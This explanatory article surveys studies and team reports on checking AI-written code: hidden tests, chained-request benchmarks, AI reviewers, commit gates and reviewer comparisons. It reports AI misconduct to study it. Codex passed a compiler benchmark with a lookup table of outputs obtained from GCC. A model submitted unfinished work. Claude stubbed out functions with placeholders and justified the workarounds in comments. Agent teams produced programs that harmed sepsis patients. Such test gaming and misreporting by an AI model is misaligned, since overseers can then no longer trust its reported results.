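| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepted invalid programs |

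The final Codex "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its correct output. Codex got those outputs by running the tests through GCC, an established compiler. The software that managed the attempts chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler. Testing with any new input would expose the trick, but so would a quick look at the source code.

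Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate tricks like this were rare. Most failures resembled the one in the SQL database, where each feature worked on its own but the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that another feature had added. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest builder would probably have a gap too. The gap is better read as how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

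Showing agents tests of combined features had mixed results. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. More visible tests seem to help when the builder can do the work but doesn't know it matters.

Claude's C Compiler is a different case, because people supervised its development and it wasn't built for this benchmark. It passed an outside suite of more than 900 programs that compiler makers use. But an independent suite can have gaps too. This one contains only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler would reject invalid ones, and the compiler accepted, for example, a function call with too many arguments.

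Telling a builder that hidden tests exist doesn't remove the gap either. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude and Codex improved a program for Quran recitation data, and both knew that a hidden set existed and that memorizing the visible examples wouldn't help. Codex's best run reached an error of 0.0075 on the visible examples and Claude's best reached 0.0441, which made Codex's program look nearly six times as good. On the hidden data, Codex's error was slightly higher than Claude's, at 0.0869 versus 0.0796. The experiment had only five runs, too few to rank the two agents.

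### Twenty requests in a row

Real projects grow one request at a time, so an undetected fault can affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026 by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon, measured this with 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request reproduces a change that the project's developers made, and the tests they added became the hidden tests. Language models wrote the specifications from those tests, without the developers' code.

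An agent received each request in a fresh conversation, together with the code it had left after the previous request. It could edit files and run code and tests, and it submitted its work when it judged the request finished. The researchers then ran the hidden tests without telling the agent the results, and sent the next request whether or not the code had passed. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. A chain was complete if the final code passed all its hidden tests.

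The agents completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts, on average, reached the end without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

The same agents complete about 95% of requests when each request starts from correct code. Much of the fall to 51% occurs because failures compound over a chain. An agent with a 95% success rate would complete 20 requests in a row only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant failure rate per request predicted each model's share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that agents get worse as a chain goes on.

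A separate comparison shows that undetected mistakes make later requests more likely to fail. Three models attempted the same requests starting both from their own code, which contained an undetected mistake, and from the developers' correct code. Their failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points higher when they started from their own faulty code, although the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. When their own earlier code was correct, the models did almost as well as when they started from the developers' code.

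The agents' own tests did little to predict failures on the hidden tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. In a more extreme example from Jarmak, one model submitted work in every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an outside check.

The most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that already worked. Usually the agent had built the broken feature itself, in an earlier conversation it could no longer see. In one chain, GPT-5.6 wrote some decorators (Python functions that wrap other functions) for one request and had to extend them for a later one. It saw in the project's history that they were new, concluded that no existing behavior needed protecting, and redesigned them. Two hidden tests from the earlier request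 then failed.

A fresh context has a drawback here, and visible tests can reduce it. In a related experiment, leaving the tests for earlier requests in the project raised success on the next request by four to five points for the two models with reliable data. So it makes sense to give the builder the tests for finished features, where they prevent regressions, and to hide new scenarios for the feature it is building.

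### Reviewers that could run the code

To test whether a second agent would catch the mistakes, the researchers took 109 wrong programs from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request. Every model then judged all 2,180 programs, including its own.

Each reviewer worked in a fresh environment without the hidden tests or any information about the author. It could read the finished code, write tests and run them, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time. It then accepted the program, rejected it or abstained.

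| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
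| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Overall, the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the wrong programs. The GPT models rejected many more of them, but they rejected correct programs almost as often as wrong ones. A team that switched from a Claude reviewer to GPT-6 Astra would mainly get a stricter reviewer, as happened in some of the cross-model review experiments.

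The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they were much more lenient toward their own work, but this doesn't show that they were worse at judging it.

Running the code didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' tests exercised the program in at least 94% of reviews, and the results barely changed when the researchers counted only those reviews. In another experiment, four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, as a black-box validator would. Only 30% to 56% of these suites passed on the developers' correct code, so when a validator's test fails, the mistake is often in the test.

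The hidden tests can also be wrong. An AI judge examined the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts, and a second one reran the doubtful cases. This review attributed 795 of the failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Some reviewers that accepted a program that failed the hidden tests may therefore have read the specification correctly.

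### What one message from outside can do

In a further experiment, the researchers told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could have been due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points. Each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls.

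Telling the agents that the code was faulty mattered more than starting a new session. When the researchers opened a new session on the same faulty code without mentioning a fault, the agents did no better on the next request. After a successful repair, the agents failed the next request no more often than they did on code that had been correct all along.

The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when they knew only that something had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. For two models, naming the failing tests in one round worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something had failed. These results are the main argument for telling the builder the input and the observed result, even though that scenario can then no longer serve as a hidden test. A team can give the builder a full report on one scenario and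 keep a similar one hidden to check the repair.

Occasional false alarms did little harm. The researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, and the work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Falsely rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by two points at most. These agents could investigate and leave the code unchanged, unlike a reviewer that has to return a whole program.

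On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% expected by chance. Nineteen chains remained incomplete after all 80 attempts.

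Shared difficulty could produce this pattern, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, but so could incomplete specifications. The developers' code passes every hidden test, so solutions exist, but the specifications may not give enough information to work them out. The researchers have planned a human review of a sample of the specifications but haven't reported the results. In either case, replacing one of these models with another would not have completed the 19 chains.

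### A new model or new evidence?

A team adding one more check can use another model or give the same model new information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options directly, though not on code. Its agents operate computer systems, where they restart jobs, change access rights and alter databases. A commit gate checks an action the agent proposes before it takes effect.

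Suppose an agent proposes a database change that needs a manager's approval, and the manager has just withdrawn that approval. The agent read an out-of-date copy of the record that still shows the approval. A verifier that checks a second screen fed by the same copy will see the approval too. An independently updated copy would probably show the withdrawal.

The benchmark has 2,880 such situations, some without faults and some with stale or incomplete data. Every vote used two calls and approved an action only if both calls approved it. The first call always used the same model and the shared source. The second call changed the model, the source, both or neither. The table shows how many of 849 unsafe actions each type of vote approved.

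| Second call | Shared source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The share of unsafe actions approved fell by 40.9 percentage points when only the source changed and by 11.3 points when only the model changed. The advantage came from cases in which the independent source was better. When only the shared source was out of date, a vote by two models that both read it approved 81.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 7.3% when the second model read the independent source. When every source was degraded, the two models reading different sources still approved 41.4%.

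Adding the second model, Phi-4-mini, to a vote that already used both sources cut unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all cases, but it also cut the share of tasks finished safely without a person from 45.3% to 27.5%. Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of safe actions when it read the independent source. Some of the improvement therefore came from approving fewer actions of every kind, and the new model may contribute less than the drop in unsafe actions suggests.

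Both verifiers were also very small, with about four billion parameters each, and ran on a laptop. The researchers chose where to put the faults, and put many in the shared source, where only an independent source could reveal them. Real systems may have a different mixture of faults, so the 40.9-point figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

The effect did not recur when the same verifiers judged answers to questions about company accounts in financial documents, with errors planted in some of the tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the faulty table and 20% when it read the correct one. Neither verifier did better with the correct table, which suggests that a verifier has to understand the evidence to benefit from it.

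Showing an agent good evidence may not stop it from taking an unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues showed the independent source to agents that had proposed something unsafe and let them reconsider once, and 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe. A validator's failed scenario should therefore block the release until somebody has explained it, not just appear in the builder's next message.

In software, two models that read the same code are like two verifiers that read the same copy. Running the program adds another source by showing what the code does. But if the builder and the validator both use one specification to determine the correct result, the specification is still a shared source.

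### When the specification is wrong

Suppose someone wrote the shop's discount formula with the current price in the denominator by mistake. Claude implements that formula, GPT writes tests that require 25% for the item cut from $100 to $80, and Gemini sees "25%" on the screen and passes the scenario. All three models have done their jobs, but customers see a 25% discount instead of the correct 20%.

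This puts a floor under the number of faults that get through. If a share s of all faults comes from the specification, and the checkers together miss a share m of the rest, the total share missed is

s + (1 − s)m.

With s at 10%, improving the checkers from m = 20% to m = 7% lowers the total from 28% to 16.3%. Perfect checkers would still miss 10%. A checker might flag an odd formula, but it can't determine whether the shop intended it.

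*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The paper describes an AI system that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name. The system reported a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the program was regenerating them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever its users put in, because it seemed too obvious to mention.

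Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the same specification and test environment may examine the program more closely, but they bring no new evidence that the specification is right. The argument is based on cases, not an experiment.

To prepare BOBA-Bench, researchers had models from three families compare each AI-written specification with the developers' tests and check whether it left out anything a builder needed. All three accepted 74.6% of the specifications on the first review. Two of the models then rewrote most of the rest, and the researchers dropped those that remained in dispute. This suggests that models can find many gaps when they have something outside the specification to compare it with. But all three had accepted the specifications for 14 chains that the researchers later had to remove because the hidden tests depended on how the developers had written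 earlier features, which the specifications didn't describe.

Ambiguity is easier to detect than a plain error, because models may read an unclear sentence differently. Before building the software, a team can give several models the same list of awkward cases and ask each for the expected result. If one model would show the item with a 24.875% discount under the 25% filter and another would hide it, the shop's owner has to decide which result is correct. But agreement doesn't prove that the sentence is clear, since the models may all choose the same reading by default.

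### Evidence from outside the specification

To find errors in the specification itself, a team needs a reference that somebody didn't derive from it.

| Reference | What it could reveal in the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | Products with no original price | Kinds of products the shop hasn't sold yet |
| An older program | Items whose discount changes for no stated reason | Mistakes that both versions share |
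| User examples | A clearance item that should never appear | Cases that nobody thinks to mention |
| Copies of outside services | An order that survives a failed payment | Ways in which the real service differs |
| Formal properties | A discount of more than 100% | Errors that satisfy the property |

Real data supplies unusual inputs, but usually not the correct outputs for them. The team can replay past orders through the new program and have a person check the surprising results. It can then release the program to a small group of customers first, with a tested way to withdraw it, as Krentsel and colleagues recommend.

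An older program supplies answers to compare against, so the team runs both versions on the whole catalog and investigates every difference. Some differences will be requested changes, and others will be old bugs that the new version fixed. The builder shouldn't be able to run the older program during this check. Codex's lookup table contained correct answers only because Codex could run GCC.

User examples are useful because people can often judge a particular case more easily than they can state a general rule. An owner who sees a clearance item in the filtered list will object, even if they never thought to write down that clearance items should be left out. They may also change their mind after using the program, so a few examples at the start won't cover everything they want. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before they ask for the next one.

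Copies of outside services let a team test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real ones. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* imitates services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, and McCarthy reports that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. But if the software's builder and the copy's author misread the documentation in the same way, the software will work with the copy and fail with the real service.

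A formal property is a statement that must hold for every input. The property "No discount exceeds 100%" exposes the faulty formula, which gives 150% for an item cut from $100 to $40. Another reasonable property, that doubling both prices leaves the discount unchanged, holds for both the correct and the faulty formula. A proof can cover every input, but only for the chosen property and under the assumed conditions. One property can describe everything users want from the arithmetic of a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, but few requirements for a shop are that complete.

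Some properties need checking at the moment of the action. For example, a shop may correctly tell two customers that one item is left, and both may then try to buy it. Zheng and colleagues created 36 situations in which the data changed after the last check. Every policy that relied only on verifier models took the same 12 unsafe actions. A database rule that checked some of the conditions in a separate step beforehand allowed 16 unsafe actions. A database rule that rechecked all the conditions while making the change allowed none, in these or in the experiment's other 180 situations.

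## What do teams report, and how can they measure the benefit?

Many companies now have AI agents review AI-written code, but few measure what the reviews achieve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, so many organizations must do both.

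The 47% could include agents that review in their original session, agents that start fresh, and teams that also use a second model, so it doesn't show how common the rotation is. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach production, fewer than the 30% that track their AI tools' token use. Another 24% track no review measures.

Teams hand reviews to agents partly because of the amount of code. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. It also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which show that the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani warns that Faros AI and CodeRabbit both sell products in this market.

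### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how a change gets from an engineer's computer to the public. Claude first runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Once the engineer proposes the change to the team, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that pass the vote by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. A failed automatic test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

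A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The tests run again on the latest version of the project, and Anthropic's own staff use the new feature before the public does. If something still goes wrong, the team can switch the feature off or revert the change.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer points out that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude. The process separates contexts and gives reviewers different jobs, but it uses only one model family.

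From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have gone up. For example, if a team went from reverting 5% of 1,000 merged changes to reverting 3% of 2,000, its reverts would rise from 50 to 60.

The fall in the share is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the reviews alone, because better models or smaller changes could also have lowered it. The team also sometimes repairs a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and changes merged in September had less time to cause problems than those merged in June.

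InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions two problems with the process. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change it was reviewing. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score.

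Anthropic has published one figure for the value of a separate grader. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that adding one raised success by up to 10 percentage points in internal tests on generating structured files. The baseline was an ordinary prompting loop, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the separation.

### A second model after Claude

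In paddo's workflow, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews a change after Claude has reviewed it, and Claude then checks each reported bug against the code. The log lists 51 of these second-model reviews between September 20 and October 27, 2026. Claude confirmed at least one bug from 45 of them and a serious bug from 29. One bug, which Codex and Grok found separately, counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

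Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 29 reviews with serious findings reported 44 serious bugs in about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews covered a single large change. According to paddo, some of the bugs may also have been introduced after the first review, because developers sometimes added code before the second. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts from the review reports, and paddo checked only some of them.

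The log also lacks a second Claude review of the same code. If a fresh Claude session had found serious bugs on 25 of those 51 occasions, a team could have had most of the benefit without a second model, but if it had found them on only five, the case for changing models would be much stronger. In Song's experiment, GPT did better as the second reviewer, but the experiment used planted errors in short pieces of work. To compare the two, paddo would have to give the fresh Claude session exactly the version of the code that the other model reviewed.

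Claude's role as judge adds another uncertainty. If Claude misses a bug because it doesn't recognize the behavior as wrong, it may also reject another model's correct report of that bug. The log would then list a real bug as a false alarm.

paddo's benchmarks provide better evidence that some mistakes persist when the same model tries again. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no model from any company succeeded. However, these are mistakes in writing code, not in reviewing it.

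Other developers have adopted the same rule. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) sends code to a reviewer from a different model family only after the code has passed the cheap automatic checks. A lead model then verifies the reviewer's findings and reruns everything on the exact version the team will merge. Bronsdon accepts that two model families can still make the same mistake.

### Separate reviewers in the Bun rewrite

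Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

The rewrite used separate reviewers, but all of them were Claude. For each file, one Claude instance wrote the Rust version, two more reviewed it in their own contexts, and a fourth applied the fixes. The reviewers had to look for reasons the code would fail and never edited it. Sumner compares this to human code review, where an author who wants to merge a change may think it is ready too soon.

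When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with placeholders and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

Bun also had an existing test suite, which a new program usually lacks. Its developers had built the suite, with more than a million assertions, before the rewrite began, so if the Claude translating a file misread the code, the expected answers didn't change. All the tests passed on every platform before Sumner merged the code. Even so, a Russian news article, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), reports 19 known regressions, which the developers say they have fixed.

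Nobody repeated Bun's Rust rewrite with one reviewer or none, so we can't tell from the project how many bugs the reviewers caught. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code among the conditions for repeating the rewrite.

### When each agent leaves the checking to others

Sharing a job among agents can make each of them check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

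The agents knew both goals, but the program couldn't meet both, so they had to choose between them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those patients and discharged everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily avoid the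 problem, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams across all the models. After a statistical adjustment for those three behaviors, the difference was only 3.9 points, so the behaviors account for

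(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. The usual name for this is diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people who fail to act because others could. The adjustment doesn't prove that less checking caused the worse results, and on the news task the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding review did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

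In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' scores by 31.8 points, compared with 26.4 for the safety lead alone and 15.2 for the written requirements alone. The written requirements hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so they probably worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious.

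A rotation could give the black-box validator the same responsibility for the whole program, though the validator would have to report faults to the builder instead of fixing them. The size of the benefit is hard to predict because the experiment used only Claude models and measured how agents chose between conflicting goals, not how often they missed ordinary bugs.

### A test with the team's own bugs

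A team can test whether a second model is worth paying for by having it review code from just before bug fixes the team has already made. The code just after each fix serves as a correct version for comparison, and the difference between the two shows what a reviewer should have found. Kwon built an answer key in much the same way, by keeping a clean copy of nearly every file with a planted defect.

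The choice of bugs can bias the result. If Claude has been reviewing the team's code, the bugs that reached customers are mostly ones that Claude missed, and almost any other reviewer would look good by comparison. The team should use bugs that people or tests found before any model reviewed the code.

Claude and GPT then each review every program twice, in fresh sessions, with the same files, instructions and permissions. The team can pair two reviews by Claude, two by GPT or one by each, so every arrangement uses two calls. Before seeing any results, it should decide which reviews to pair and what counts as finding the bug.

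Next, the team gives each pair's reports to the builder, with a clean copy of the program each time, and reruns the tests. The results show how many bugs the reports helped to fix and how many working programs they led the builder to break. The team should also record the cost of the reviews and the time people spend on false alarms.

Suppose the test set contains 60 faulty programs and 60 correct ones, each from a different change. The results for the faulty programs might look like this:

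| | Claude and GPT find the bug | Claude and GPT miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude reviews find the bug | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Two Claude reviews miss it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 11 | 60 |

The mixed pair finds nine more bugs. Both pairs reviewed the same programs, so only the 15 programs on which they disagree help to decide which is better. The mixed pair did better on 12 of these and worse on three. If the pairs were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a coin, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

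p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035.

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 15 tosses can give zero, one, two or three heads. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Kwon also uses to compare the same runs before and after a second pass.

Suppose the other results are as follows:

| Result | Claude twice | Claude and GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs repaired | 34 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
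| Correct programs with a false alarm | 6 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Correct programs broken | 1 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

On this test set, the mixed pair repairs seven more programs and breaks two more, for a net gain of five working programs. But half the programs in the set are faulty, far more than in most real work. If only 100 of 1,000 real changes were faulty, the same rates would give about 12 more repairs, 30 more broken programs and 105 more false alarms. The mixed pair would then do more harm than good, as GPT did when it rewrote Claude's drafts in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

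The estimate of 30 broken programs depends on the difference between three and one, which could easily be chance. The team would need many more correct programs in its test set before deciding. It could also have the builder confirm each reported bug with a failing test before changing anything, then count the broken programs again.

### Eight cases, three runs each

Running each case several times doesn't increase the number of cases tested. Kwon's results for each of the eight test files show how much this matters. In the simplest version of the review system, Codex and Gemini reviewed each file once. In another version, they made a second pass without seeing each other's findings.

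| File | Runs that found the defect, one pass | Runs that found the defect, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

A test on these results gives p = 0.017, which most researchers would call significant, but it treats them as 24 independent trials, and runs on the same file tend to agree. Kwon tested four versions in all, and in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it.

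Grouping the runs by file leaves eight comparisons. Three are ties, and the two-pass version wins the other five. If neither version were better, all five would favor the same version with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only five untied files, no result could fall below that threshold. Six wins and no losses would give 0.031.

The two-pass version found the defect in eight more runs than the one-pass version, but only two of those came from the second pass. It had already found the defect in 20 runs after its first pass, when its instructions were identical to those of the one-pass version. The other six may be ordinary variation between runs, although Kwon couldn't rule out a difference in model version or settings.

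More files would help, but more runs on the same eight would not. Kwon calculates that if one version wins on half the files and ties on the rest, a study needs 15 files for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it wins on only 30% and ties on the rest, the study needs 25. A real reviewer will sometimes lose, so a team should plan for more files.

The same problem would affect the example with 60 programs if they were really 20 bugs with three runs each. Bugs from the same change should also be grouped, so paddo's 29 serious findings are weaker evidence than they first appear. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a reviewer's results vary, as long as the team combines them into one result per change before running the test.

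When a team tries many reviewers, there is also a risk that one does well by luck. Kwon made four comparisons, and correcting for that number raised the smallest grouped p-value from 0.0625 to 0.25. A team can avoid much of this risk by choosing one main comparison in advance. It should also hold back some bugs while it adjusts the reviewers' instructions, and repeat the comparison on those bugs when it changes either model.
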